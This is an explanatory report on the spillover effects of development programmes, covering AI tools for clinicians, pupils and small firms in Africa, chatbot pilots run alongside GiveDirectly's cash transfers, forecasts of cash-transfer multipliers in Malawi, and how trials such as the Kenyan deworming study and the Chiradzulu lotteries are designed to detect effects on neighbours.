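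The best trials in poor countries concern clinicians, pupils and small firms. The largest, reported in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), covered 39,849 visits to 15 primary care clinics in Nairobi. Randomly chosen clinicians could use an AI tool that checked their notes during a visit and warned of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records judged that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than the others. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ clearly between the groups.

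Two findings from the Nairobi study matter for patients outside those visits. Clinicians with the tool triggered fewer serious warnings as the study went on, which suggests that they were learning, and what they learned would help their later patients. Visits also took longer, with a median of about 16 minutes instead of 13. In an eight-hour day without breaks, a clinician could see 30 patients instead of 36. That is no problem in a quiet clinic, but in a full one some patients would wait longer or go home.

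The pupils' results are good too. De Simone and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, tested a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which secondary pupils practised English with an AI chatbot under teachers' guidance. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations more than those of pupils outside the programme. The control group got no extra lessons, so part of the gain may come from the additional hours with a teacher. In Ghana, Henkel and colleagues (2024) found a gain of 0.37 in maths growth scores after eight months with an AI tutor on WhatsApp. Their trial assigned whole schools and included only 11, so differences between schools could account for some of the gain.

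In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues (2024) gave some of 640 Kenyan business owners an AI mentor and the others a standard business guide. The mentor did not change average profits or revenue, but owners who were already successful did 15–20% better with it, depending on the version of the paper, and struggling owners did 8–10% worse. The struggling owners seem to have asked it about harder problems.

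| Trial | Effect on users | Effect on others that the trial could not measure |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, Nairobi | 16% fewer diagnostic errors | Waiting times at full clinics, custom at rival clinics |
| Secondary pupils, Nigeria | English up 0.23 standard deviations | Paid tutors, teachers' time for other classes |
| Pupils, Ghana | Maths up 0.37 | Paid tutors, neighbouring schools |
| Business owners, Kenya | No average change | Rival shops, suppliers and customers |

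None of these four trials could measure how the tool affected people who did not use it. That matters most for the Kenyan firms. If a successful shop grows 20% by taking customers from the shop next door, the town gains very little.

An older trial of ordinary business training suggests that this need not happen. In *Growing Markets through Business Training for Female Entrepreneurs*, McKenzie and Puerto (2021) randomly chose both the Kenyan markets where they offered training and the women in those markets who got it. Three years later, the trained women were selling and earning more. There was no sign that their untrained competitors were worse off, and the markets as a whole seemed to attract more customers. An AI mentor might do the same if it helps owners find new products or buyers, but one that mostly suggests lower prices would be more likely to hurt rivals.

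### The chatbot pilots in Malawi and Rwanda

GiveDirectly has added Ulangizi ("advice"), a farming chatbot run by the charity Opportunity International, to its cash programme in Chiradzulu. The chatbot works on WhatsApp in Chichewa and English, and it takes voice notes and photos as well as text, so people who can't read well can use it. GiveDirectly offered subsidised smartphones to 2,800 recipients, and 1,462 had received one by June 2025.

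GiveDirectly is recording how much recipients use the chatbot, whether it changes how they spend their cash, what they think of it, and how many phones are stolen or resold. It has not yet published results on harvests or incomes. Everything it is recording concerns people who got a phone, so it would miss a change in fertiliser prices or in how often neighbours ask each other for advice. Microfinance weakened such advice ties in Karnataka, even between people who never borrowed. A chatbot could do the same by giving people less reason to visit a knowledgeable neighbour, although a family with a phone might equally become the one that others visit.

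In a similar pilot in Rwanda, use quickly went beyond the original purpose. Between November 2025 and April 2026, 832 recipients sent 21,169 messages, voice notes, photos and menu taps, or about 25 each. They asked about markets and livestock, but also about marriage and sick children. One message reads, "When will the support reach us? Since our neighbors have received it?"

GiveDirectly next plans to compare cash alone with cash and a chatbot, and says it won't expand the chatbot unless economic outcomes clearly improve.

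### When the service stops

People reorganise their work around a service that is reliable and free, so losing it can leave them worse off than if they had never had it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company therefore had to switch both models off for every customer.

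Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the Commerce Department lifted the limits on 30 June after a review. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Customers worldwide had lost a service because of a decision by a government that many of them could not vote for or appeal to. Borrowers in Indian states far from Andhra Pradesh lost their loans in a similar way.

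The harm from losing an AI tool depends on whether the service has kept enough staff to work without it. Suppose a health service has ten clinicians who each see 30 patients a day, and an AI tool lets each see 40. Eight clinicians can now treat the same 300 patients, so the service does not replace two who leave. If the tool is then unavailable for 19 days, the eight can see only 240 patients a day. The service turns away 60 people a day, or 1,140 in all, who would have been treated if it had never adopted the tool. If it had kept all ten clinicians and used the tool to treat more patients, it would have gone back to treating 300 a day.

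Some direct evidence on short interruptions comes from a 12-day ban on bulk text messages across India in 2010, which cut off a service that sent farmers daily crop prices. Plausibly Exogenous' *Text Messages* (2025) describes a study by Parker, Ramdas and Savva, which found that prices differed more from place to place during the ban. Buyers and sellers who had never subscribed faced those prices too.

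Relying on AI can also weaken people's skills. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand Turkish high school pupils received different kinds of help with maths practice. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than pupils without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints prepared with teachers largely removed the harm.

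Similar losses may occur among experienced professionals. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics where doctors had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one growth in 22% of examinations, down from 28% before it was introduced. A change in the mix of patients between the two periods could explain part of the fall. In Nairobi, by contrast, clinicians seemed to improve with a tool that pointed out their mistakes after they had formed their own judgement. The design of the tool probably matters more than whether it uses AI.

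Health ministries can reduce the danger by keeping a second supplier ready. They can also download a model and run it themselves so that no foreign company can switch it off, but they would then need their own staff and computers.

### When people stop trusting one service

Filipinos' confidence in vaccines in general collapsed after the scare over Dengvaxia. Experiments suggest that people judge AI systems in a similarly broad way. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 studies in which 3,724 people read about mistakes in public services, such as the payment of benefits. When an AI system had made the mistake, participants were more inclined to expect mistakes from other AI systems. When a human official had made it, they generalised less to other officials. The researchers attribute this difference to people seeing AI systems as much alike and human beings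 as different from one another.

Those participants only read about the mistakes, so the result may not predict what families do after losing a harvest or a child. Still, it suggests that a bad farming chatbot could make people less willing to use a good medical one. Trust could also carry over, so a farmer who has had two good seasons with an accurate forecast may believe the next AI message she gets, even if it is from a scammer.

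People's trust in an AI service can also affect their trust in the programme that delivers it, and vice versa. Rwandan recipients valued the chatbot partly because it felt private, although GiveDirectly tells them when they enrol that its staff may review their conversations. GiveDirectly removes names before analysing the messages and refers people with dangerous or urgent problems to its call centre. If private messages leaked anyway, villagers might also become suspicious of the cash payments. This has not happened, and the only evidence that it could is by analogy with vaccines.

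### Optimists and sceptics

The World Bank hopes AI could help poor countries achieve a century of development in a decade because expertise is so scarce there. Where there is one clinician for thousands of people, AI has few local workers to displace. The gains for pupils in Nigeria and patients in Nairobi came from models of 2024 and 2025, which are much weaker than those available now. Information can also be free to the next user, so its spillovers could be large and beneficial. Farmers who diagnose a crop disease early protect the fields around them, just as a vaccinated child protects others.

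Sceptics point to how little earlier phone services achieved. The Ugandan marketplace worked as intended but did not transform farmers' incomes. Advice on fertiliser is of little use to a farmer who can't afford it, and a better price in the next town does not help if the road is impassable. Access is also a problem. By June 2025, only about half of the people GiveDirectly had offered a phone in Malawi had received one.

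AI could also widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Cerutti and colleagues (2025) estimate in the International Monetary Fund paper *The Global Impact of AI* that AI's effect on growth could be more than twice as large in rich countries as in low-income ones, because rich countries are better prepared and have more work that AI can help with. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that labour-saving AI could make poor countries poorer, because many of them earn their export income from cheap labour. In that case, free services would reach people who were losing their export jobs, and an AI dividend might miss these same people.

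Much of this disagreement is about what holds poor families back. AI advice should raise incomes on its own if they mainly lack knowledge, but do little on its own if they mainly lack money, inputs or roads. GiveDirectly's working hypothesis is that cash and information each make the other more valuable, and its planned comparison of cash alone with cash plus a chatbot will test that for the recipients themselves.

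## Can second-order effects be forecast before a programme starts?

Economists can now forecast in some detail how a large cash programme will change local prices and output, but nobody has yet checked such forecasts against results. The first proper test is under way in Chiradzulu, the Malawian district where GiveDirectly is paying about $550 to every adult in randomly chosen villages. Several teams have published predictions before seeing the results. Problems with trust, politics and delivery caused much of the harm in earlier programmes, and they are harder to forecast.

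### The forecasting exercise in Malawi

Six teams visited the study area in July 2025 and could suggest questions for the surveys. Between January and April 2026 they received data on households, businesses, markets and prices that researchers had collected before the cash arrived. According to the exercise's public registration, each team is encouraged to register a plan before it gets the later data. The plan should state a measure of success, such as a predicted multiplier, and how the team will judge whether its model achieved it.

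As of July 2026, Egger, Henning and colleagues (2026) had begun follow-up surveys for *The General Equilibrium Effects of Large Universal Cash Transfers in Malawi* but had not yet estimated any effects of the cash. Their first endline survey runs from January to December 2027.

Even the size of the payments relative to the local economy is uncertain. The average household receives about $1,200, which Egger and colleagues put at 71% of a year's consumption. GiveDirectly's *We know cash transfers improve lives. Can they transform entire economies?* (2026) puts the total at about 85% of local output in the areas that get cash. Buera and colleagues report that households in the south of the district earn an average of only $650 a year, which would make the payment nearly twice their yearly earnings. Rural families earn much of their living in ways that surveys measure badly. A forecast that misjudges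 the size of the local economy can be wrong even if its economic reasoning is right.

### Idle shops or outside suppliers

Kim and VanVuren (2026), in *Slackness, Openness, and the Anatomy of Cash Transfer Multipliers*, ask whether earlier cash programmes barely raised prices because of idle capacity in local shops (slack) or trade with other places (openness). If the reason is slack, a charity should pay isolated villages where shops are quiet, but not so much that the shops reach full capacity. If it is openness, the charity should pay well-connected villages, but not so many at once that outside suppliers run short.

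Kim and VanVuren distinguish slack from openness by comparing how much local consumption and local income rise per dollar transferred. Suppose two villages each receive $100 and spend it all, so consumption rises by $100 in both. In the first, the money goes to local millers and tailors with time to spare, and local income rises by most of $100. In the second, $80 goes to shops in the next town, and local income rises by only about $20. A small gap between the consumption and income multipliers therefore suggests slack, and a large gap suggests openness.

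Two measurements from Chiradzulu matter most in the model. Observers secretly recorded what business owners were doing every three minutes and found that they spent 71% of their time waiting for customers or otherwise idle. Surveys showed that 57% of household spending becomes income within the same traditional authority, one of the district's ten administrative areas.

The basic model predicts that prices will not rise and that output in the study area will rise by $1.15 per dollar transferred. In the villages that get cash, it predicts that consumption will rise by $1.08 and income by $1.13, so Chiradzulu behaves like a slack economy. The model would still predict no price rise if shops had only half the capacity that Kim and VanVuren estimate.

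The rounds-of-spending formula gives almost the same multiplier. If people spend 93 cents of each dollar, as they did in Kenya, and 57% of that stays local, then

m = 0.93 × 0.57 ≈ 0.53, and M = 0.53 / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 1.13

The close match is partly luck, because the formula leaves out changes in how people use their time. But the formula shows why the forecast is well below the $2.50 measured in Kenya, where villages kept more of the money. When Kim and VanVuren set the openness of their model Malawian economy to Kenya's level and changed nothing else, the multiplier rose to about 1.6.

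### Why the forecast is a range

The forecast multiplier ranges from 1.1 to 1.5 because nobody knows how quickly people switch from farming to business. Suppose ten stallholders share 100 customers a day, and a maize farmer stops farming to open an eleventh stall. She takes some of the others' customers, but the 100 people buy no more in total, and the village grows less maize. Because of this loss, the multiplier is only 1.1 if people switch freely after the cash arrives, compared with 1.5 if they can't switch at all.

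Kim and VanVuren registered a prediction of 1.5 because the model fits Kenya better without switching. The measured multiplier in Kenya was 2.58, and the model gives 2.5 without switching and 1.6 with free switching.

This check is weaker than it looks. Kim and VanVuren already knew the Kenyan result. Nobody had measured idle time in Kenya, so they used the Malawian figure. They took another input, the share of the cash that people spend, from the Kenyan trial itself. The Kenyan estimate is also imprecise. They put the bottom of its 95% range at 1.34, so the predictions from both versions of their model fall inside it.

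The Malawi trial may not settle the question of switching either. In the model of Kenya, people work about 2.25 extra hours a week in their businesses in the first month. Kim and VanVuren calculate that a trial like the Kenyan one would detect a rise of that size only 16% of the time. The range leaves out other sources of error, such as mistakes in the survey data, so it understates their uncertainty.

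Kim and VanVuren's April 2026 draft predicted a multiplier of 1.83, but the forecast changed in the June draft. Both drafts describe their figures as pre-registered. Several inputs changed, including the share of spending that stays local, which fell from 67% to 57%. In the simple formula, that change alone lowers the multiplier from about 1.6 to 1.1. Economists should correct a model when they find better data, but the two forecasts could get very different scores, so the team has to commit to one before the results arrive.

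### Where the teams disagree

Kim and VanVuren mostly leave out hired labour, because wages make up less than 1% of local businesses' input costs. Buera and colleagues focus on the labour market and predict that wages will rise by more than 3% in the area that gets cash, as business owners invest and some workers start businesses. The share of people running a business rises by only about 0.3 percentage points at its peak, and owners who were already rich do most of the investing.

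The model predicts that in the neighbouring area, wages rise a little because some workers leave for the area with cash, but business owners invest less and average income falls. How easily people can work in the other area affects how the gains are shared more than it affects their total. Local workers get more of the benefit, through wages, if workers rarely move, while business owners gain more if workers move freely.

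| Forecast by | Effect of the cash | Neighbouring area without cash |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and VanVuren | Output across the study area up $1.10–1.50 per dollar, prices unchanged | Gains some sales to recipients |
| Buera and colleagues | Wages up over 3%, business ownership up about 0.3 points | Wages up slightly, income and investment down |
| Mendes and colleagues | Output up about $1 per dollar in a small programme | Can lose output while Malawi restricts the movement of savings across its border |

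The models differ most in their forecasts for neighbours, so results for neighbours will be the most useful for choosing between them. In Siaya, Kenya, neighbours' spending rose by 13%. A fall in neighbours' income in Chiradzulu would support Buera and colleagues' model and give distributors reason not to rely on the Kenyan result elsewhere.

Other economists are studying different questions about the same programme. *Macro Impacts of Cash Transfers on Development* (2026), a conference agenda from STEG, a research programme that helps to fund the exercise, lists papers on whether cash can change the structure of an economy, who gains most from different kinds of large investment, and how to measure what extra money is worth to a family. Each team chooses its own measure of success, so the results will not show which model is best unless the teams also answer a common question, such as how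 much neighbours' income changes in the first year.

### How well experts predict trials

Experts predict the results of experiments much better as a group than alone. In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis (2022) asked 863 academic experts to forecast the results of seven large experiments in Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. Individual experts correctly predicted which of two policies would have the larger effect 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The average forecast of 30 experts was right 86% of the time. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academics to forecast how different incentives would affect effort on an online typing task. The average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones.

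Choosing the better of two policies is easier than predicting how large an effect will be, and people who run programmes tend to expect too much. *The Impact of Vocational Training for the Unemployed* (Hirshleifer, McKenzie and colleagues, 2016) evaluates a large Turkish training scheme and finds that its average effect on employment was close to zero, far below what officials or applicants had expected. *Long-Run Effects of Aid* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2023) revisits a village development programme in Sierra Leone 11 years after it began. It compares the results with forecasts by academics and policymakers, and finds that local policymakers had been too optimistic.

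Most of these forecasts are about the people a programme treats directly. Experts have far fewer past results to learn from when forecasting spillovers. A distributor's own staff are probably also the wrong people to forecast harm, since they have the same reasons for optimism as the Turkish officials.

### How far a result carries to another place

A programme's direct effect in one place can be a poor guide to its effect in another. In *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt (2020) assembled results from 635 papers on 20 kinds of programme and found that a typical result differed from the average of similar studies by almost 100%. If earlier trials of a teaching method raised test scores by 10 points on average, the next result was about as likely to fall outside the range from 0 to 20 as inside it.

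Some of that variation comes from chance in small studies rather than real differences between places. *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (Meager, 2019) analysed seven microcredit trials together and attributed about 60% of the variation in their results to sampling. Microcredit's modest effect on borrowers therefore carries over fairly well to other places, and the forecast that credit would transform incomes was wrong nearly everywhere.

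Cash also has fairly consistent benefits for recipients. Crosta, Karlan and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Cash Transfers*, combined 114 studies of 72 programmes and found positive average effects on ten outcomes, including food consumption, income and school enrolment. They also calculated prediction intervals, which a distributor planning one programme needs because they show where its effect is likely to fall. These intervals are wider than the margin of error around the average because effects vary between programmes. Suppose 72 programmes raise monthly spending by $10 on average, and the average is accurate to within $1. If the effects of individual programmes range from a loss of $5 to a gain of $25, the next programme's effect could fall anywhere in that range.

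No comparable body of evidence exists for effects on other people. Egger (2024) proposed the Malawi trial partly to find out whether the low inflation and large multiplier found in Kenya would hold in a new setting with much larger payments.

The organisation that delivers a programme can matter as much as the place. Vivalt found smaller effects when governments ran programmes than when charities or researchers did. Bold and colleagues (2018) tested this directly in *Experimental Evidence on Scaling Up Education Reforms in Kenya*. Extra teachers on short contracts raised pupils' test scores when an international charity hired them, but had no effect when the government hired them on identical contracts. A forecast for a national chatbot could fail in the same way if it is based on a charity's pilot.

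### AI forecasters in late 2026

AI forecasters have caught up with the best human ones on questions about public events. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. No AI had won this forecasting contest, which is open to people and machines, before. Metaculus also compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a statistical tie on questions from May to August, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question. Their lead was 20 points in spring 2025.

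Language models also do well at predicting the results of experiments. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments in the United States. GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. The correlation was at least as high for unpublished studies, so the model was not just recalling results it had read. Newer models are far more capable than GPT-4.

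Surveys are easier to predict than behaviour in the field. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested an AI system on 276 field experiments from the economics literature and found its predictions were right 78% of the time. It was less accurate on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Because the experiments were published, the system may have seen some of the results in training, so its accuracy on a new programme could be lower.

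AI forecasters are therefore most useful on familiar questions, such as whether recipients will spend more on food or whether maize will become more expensive before the harvest. These questions have many past cases, and results arrive soon enough to check a forecaster's accuracy. There are only a handful of well-measured cases of large cash programmes changing a local economy, so even an AI that has read all of them has little to learn from. It also can't look up how long a miller in a particular village waits for customers, so someone has to go there and observe it.

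AI has an advantage when a distributor needs many routine forecasts. Chiradzulu has 79 market centres, and no panel of professionals would forecast the price of eggs, maize and fertiliser in each of them every month. An AI system could, and after a year the distributor would have a long record of its forecast errors.

### Easy and hard effects to forecast

Prices are the easiest second-order effect to forecast, if someone has measured idle capacity and trade beforehand. The price rise of about 1% in Khongoni is close to what Kim and VanVuren's model predicts for Chiradzulu. But their model assumes that farm goods trade at a fixed world price, so it could not have predicted the 25% rise in egg prices under the Philippine programme. A planner could have seen that risk from a list of perishable foods, the distance to the nearest town and the share of families who qualified. Price forecasts therefore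 need to cover perishable foods separately.

Forecasts of how much people will work are less reliable, because they often leave out recipients' spending and health. Employment hardly changed in Alaska, and Best and colleagues found that it rose in Brazil, although economists had reason to expect people to work less in both places.

Changes in trust and politics depend on a few people's decisions and on rare events, so their timing is very hard to predict. Scott Halstead warned about severe dengue in connection with the dengue vaccine, but his warning did not predict that Filipinos would lose confidence in vaccines in general. A forecast of wages in other Indian states would have been unlikely to include the Andhra Pradesh government's dispute with microlenders.

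The consequences of a scandal are more predictable than the scandal. A distributor can't know whether its chatbot will give fatal medical advice next year. But if it does, the distributor can reasonably expect some people to avoid other AI services, and perhaps the clinic that recommended the chatbot, much as the vaccine scares in the Philippines and Pakistan put people off other vaccines.

None of the three Malawi models in the table covers votes or trust. The researchers running the trial will study politics separately. GiveDirectly enrolled the southern part of Chiradzulu before Malawi's 16 September 2025 election and the north afterwards, so the researchers can look for effects on how people voted.

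Forecasts can also be wrong because a programme isn't delivered as planned. Polio planners roughly predicted how many outbreaks the old vaccine would start, but not how badly countries would fail to stop them. The delivery problems in Malawi have been much smaller. When Egger, Mughogho and Walker (2025) registered the trial, they expected about 130,000 recipients. By July 2026 the plan was for about 104,000, a fifth fewer. GiveDirectly also enrolled two villages by accident, and one administrative area turned out to have split into two. Any forecast based on the original plan would have overstated the cash entering the district, so a forecaster should state the predicted effect per dollar as well as the total.

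### What a usable forecast looks like

A distributor should publish a forecast before the first payment or launch, giving a range with a probability attached and saying who will measure the result and when. The following example is for an invented programme that gives cash and a health chatbot to poor families in a remote district.

| Question | Forecast | How the distributor will check |
|---|---|---|
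| How much will egg prices rise in remote markets after three months? | 80% chance of between 0 and 20% | Monthly visits to markets |
| How much will spending change among families just too well off to qualify? | 80% chance of between −3 and +10% | Survey of those families after a year |
| Will childhood vaccination fall by more than 5 percentage points in two years? | 4% chance | Clinic records and a household survey |
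| Will the chatbot be unavailable for more than a week in two years? | 30% chance | Service logs |

Statisticians score a forecast range by adding its width to a penalty if the result falls outside it, and a lower score is better. For an 80% range, the standard penalty is ten times how far outside the range the result falls. Kim and VanVuren attach no probability to their range, but we can treat it as an 80% range and compare it with a more cautious forecast.

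| Forecast multiplier | Score if the result is 1.4 | Score if the result is 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 + 10 × 1.0 = 10.4 |
| 0.5 to 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A narrow forecast scores much better than a wide one if it is right and much worse if it is wrong, so forecasters have no reason to overstate or understate their certainty. The scores mean little if the trial is as imprecise as Kenya's, because the measured result could then be further from the true one than the forecast is.

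The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. A forecaster who gave the chatbot failure a 30% chance scores 0.09 if it does not happen and 0.49 if it does. One score is little evidence of skill, so distributors would need to pool results from many programmes. They should also score a simple rule, such as "the same as in the last programme", and stop paying for a complicated model that doesn't predict better than the rule.

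A forecast can be useful before anyone has checked its accuracy. In Chiradzulu, the researchers used sales data from Khongoni and the share of nearby households due to receive cash to predict how much trade would grow in each market. In 28 of the 37 southern markets, they expected a large enough rise to tell half of the surveyed traders about it, roughly a month before the main payments. If those traders order more stock, prices may stay lower for everyone who shops there, including families who received nothing.

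## How can a pilot be built to detect second-order effects?

A pilot can detect second-order effects if researchers assign the benefit to whole places by lottery, vary the share of places covered from one area to another, and also survey people who got nothing. Drawing lots among individuals in one place is cheaper, but it hides any benefit or harm that passes between them. The classic demonstration comes from a deworming programme in Kenyan schools.

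### Why comparing classmates hides the benefit

In 1998 a Dutch charity began giving deworming drugs to pupils in Busia, a poor farming district in western Kenya. Children with worms pass the eggs into the soil or the lake, where other children pick up the infection. Treating one child should therefore protect others.

Earlier trials of deworming drugs chose at random which pupils within a school to treat. Miguel and Kremer (2004) argued in *Worms* that such trials understate the drugs' benefits, because untreated pupils also get fewer worms. In one such trial, heavy whipworm infections fell by 95% among treated pupils and by 43% among those given a placebo. Some of the fall in the placebo group may have happened without the drugs, because the researchers had chosen children with unusually many worms.

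In Busia the researchers instead assigned whole schools, dividing 75 of them into three groups of 25 that started treatment in 1998, 1999 and 2001. In early 1999, pupils in the first group had been offered the drugs for a year, while those in the second had not yet been offered any.

| Pupils with moderate or heavy infections, early 1999 | Schools treated in 1998 | Schools not yet treated |
|---|---|---|
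| Pupils who took the drugs in their school's first year | 24% | 51% |
| Pupils who did not | 34% | 55% |

Comparing classmates in the treated schools gives a benefit of 34 − 24 = 10 percentage points. Comparing schools gives 51 − 24 = 27 points for pupils who took the drugs and 55 − 34 = 21 points for those who did not. The classmate comparison misses most of the benefit to treated pupils and all of the benefit to untreated pupils.

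Pupils within a school were not randomly assigned to take the drugs, so the table is only rough evidence of how the benefit divides between treated and untreated pupils. Infection was already slightly more common among those who missed treatment, at 44% against 39%. The difference between whole schools is more reliable.

Children also mix with pupils from other schools. For each school, Miguel and Kremer counted the pupils at other schools within 3 km and between 3 and 6 km away, and how many of those pupils were at treated schools. They found fewer infections in untreated schools near treated ones, up to 6 km away. Absence from treated schools fell by about a quarter, but test scores did not improve.

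### What survived the reanalysis

Aiken, Davey and colleagues (2015), in *Re-analysis of health and educational impacts of a school-based deworming programme*, repeated the original calculations and corrected the errors they found. Hicks, Kremer and Miguel (2015), in *The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas*, compared the old and new estimates.

| Change in moderate or heavy infections | Original | Corrected |
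|---|---|---|
| Treated schools compared with untreated schools | −25 points | −31 points |
| Untreated pupils in treated schools | −12 points | −18 points |
| Schools within 3 km of treated schools | −11 points | −9 points |
| Schools 3 to 6 km from treated schools | −10 points | −5 points, could be chance |

The spillovers close to treated schools survived. The spillover beyond 3 km had come from a coding error.

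The argument over school attendance was harder to settle. In a companion paper with the same main title, Davey, Aiken and colleagues (2015) used different statistical methods. They found no clear improvement in attendance when they compared school averages one year at a time, but a strong one when they combined both years. They noted that many observations were missing and that the fieldworkers who recorded attendance knew which schools had the drugs. They concluded that there was some evidence of better attendance, with a high risk of bias.

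Hicks and colleagues, two of whom ran the original study, replied that splitting a two-year trial into single years discards much of its information. They also objected that the reanalysis gave small and large schools equal weight and ignored spillovers. When they compared only the schools treated in both years with those treated in neither, attendance was 5.9 points higher in the treated schools.

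The wider dispute over deworming has since narrowed. *A positive consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that two rival reviews now estimate the average gain in children's weight from mass treatment at 0.11 kg and 0.13 kg. The lower estimate's margin of error just includes zero.

The spread of infection to classmates and nearby schools is well supported, but the estimated effect on attendance depends more on the method of analysis. Much of the dispute was over choices the researchers could have fixed in writing before they saw any results, such as how to weight schools and when to count treatment as having begun.

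### The lotteries in Chiradzulu

Assigning whole schools or villages protects a trial from spillovers inside them. Measuring spillovers between them takes a second lottery that varies how much treatment surrounds each one. The Kenyan cash trial used this randomized saturation design, and the trial in Chiradzulu, Malawi, extends it to three levels. Egger and colleagues describe a district of 10 administrative areas, 112 village groups and 898 villages, where lotteries work as follows:

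1. In a high-saturation area, about 80% of the village groups are in the programme. In a low-saturation area, about 40% are.
2. In each of those groups, two thirds of the villages get cash. In the remaining groups, no village does.
3. In a village that gets cash, every adult can enrol.

The shares of villages that get cash are therefore

high-saturation areas: 0.80 × 2/3 ≈ 53%

low-saturation areas: 0.40 × 2/3 ≈ 27%

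A simplified version of the researchers' equation shows how to separate the effects:

spending = a + b × P + g × G + s × H

P is 1 if a household's village gets cash, G is 1 if its group contains villages that get cash, and H is 1 in a high-saturation area. Each is 0 otherwise. The following figures are invented.

| Monthly spending per household | Low-saturation area | High-saturation area |
|---|---|---|
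| Village without cash, in a group without cash | $100 | $102 |
| Village without cash, in a group with cash | $106 | $108 |
| Village with cash | $130 | $132 |

The direct effect is the difference between villages with and without cash in the same group, b = 130 − 106 = $24. The spillover is the difference between villages without cash in the two kinds of group, g = 106 − 100 = $6. Comparing the two columns gives the effect of higher saturation across the whole area, s = $2. The total effect for a village with cash in a high-saturation area is b + g + s = $32, but a trial that compared only neighbouring villages would find $24.

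Even $32 is probably too low, because cash also reached the low-saturation areas. If raising the share of groups receiving cash from 40% to 80% adds $2, then raising it from zero to 40% may also have added $2. In that case, households would have spent $98 without the programme, and the total effect would be $34. This estimate assumes that the effect grows linearly with the share of groups receiving cash. Egger and colleagues plan to test that assumption by grouping villages into five bands based on how much cash arrived nearby.

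The direct effect here includes spillovers within the village. Every adult in the village can get the cash, so the researchers cannot separate the effect of receiving it from those spillovers. That hardly matters to a distributor who intends to cover whole villages, and offering the cash to everyone avoids the harm that lotteries within villages can cause to the losers.

Two of the ten areas ended up at 60% saturation for practical reasons rather than by lottery, so Egger and colleagues will leave them out when they compare areas. That leaves about four areas on each side of the comparison, and a local drought that hit two of the four on one side could look like an effect of the cash. Surveying more households would not help, because households in the same area share its weather, roads and markets. The researchers expect to have too few areas to detect area-level effects, and may combine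 the data from Chiradzulu with data from later districts.

### How small an effect can a trial detect?

The trial's proposal, *High-Frequency Engel and Supply Curves in General Equilibrium* (Egger, Graff and colleagues, 2024), gives the smallest effects that the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting. The calculation assumes surveys of 12,000 households and slightly different saturation levels.

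| Outcome | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|
| Spending in villages with cash | 4.5% |
| Spending in nearby villages without cash | 5.4% |
| Business profits | About 20% |
| Average prices, over a year | 1% |
| Average prices, in one month | 3% |

The Chiradzulu design could detect a change of about 5.4% in neighbours' spending, which is enough to find a spillover like the 13% rise in Kenya. A cheaper benefit, such as a chatbot, might change neighbours' spending by only 1%. The smallest detectable effect is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of village groups, so finding a 1% change would take about 29 (5.4²) times as many groups, or more than 3,000. For cheap services, researchers will usually learn more by tracking the outcome they expect to change most, such as local tutors' fees, than by tracking everyone's spending.

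Some effects are brief, so the timing of surveys matters too. The Chiradzulu researchers are spreading their first follow-up surveys over a year and choosing by lottery when to survey each village group, so that they interview about 1,000 households for each month since payment. They also phoned some households after GiveDirectly had enrolled people but before it paid them. Families may work less or borrow once they know money is coming, and researchers who started surveying on payday would mistake this for normal behaviour.

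The researchers are running a similar experiment on businesses in the north of the district, where they are giving some owners grants of $500 or $1,000. Two thirds of the eligible businesses get a grant in 22 markets and one third in the other 20. Comparing owners without grants in the two kinds of market should show whether they lose customers when more of their rivals get grants. The same design would suit a trial of an AI business mentor, although Egger and colleagues warn that even 42 markets may be too few to measure such effects well.

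### How far do spillovers travel?

The comparisons above assume that spillovers stay within a village group. But people shop and work across these boundaries, so researchers also measure how much cash arrived near each village, and must decide how far out to count it.

In Kenya, the researchers kept only the nearest 2 km ring because of a statistical criterion known as BIC. It gives each version of the analysis a score, and the lowest score wins:

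score = N × log(unexplained variation) + k × log N

N is the number of villages and k is the number of terms in the equation. Adding a ring always explains a little more of the variation, but it also increases k. With 653 villages, a ring is worth keeping only if it removes at least about 1% of the remaining unexplained variation (log 653 / 653 ≈ 0.01). The study of India's public-works programme instead used a radius of 20 km, chosen in advance because workers there travel widely for jobs.

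Park (2026), in *A Design-Based Approach to Testing and Inference in (Quasi-)Experiments with Spillovers*, uses the lottery's random allocation to test such choices of distance. Suppose cash more than 2 km away has no effect. Among households with the same amount of cash within 2 km, those that the lottery happened to surround with more cash at 3 or 5 km should then be no better or worse off than the others. If they are, the 2 km cutoff is too short.

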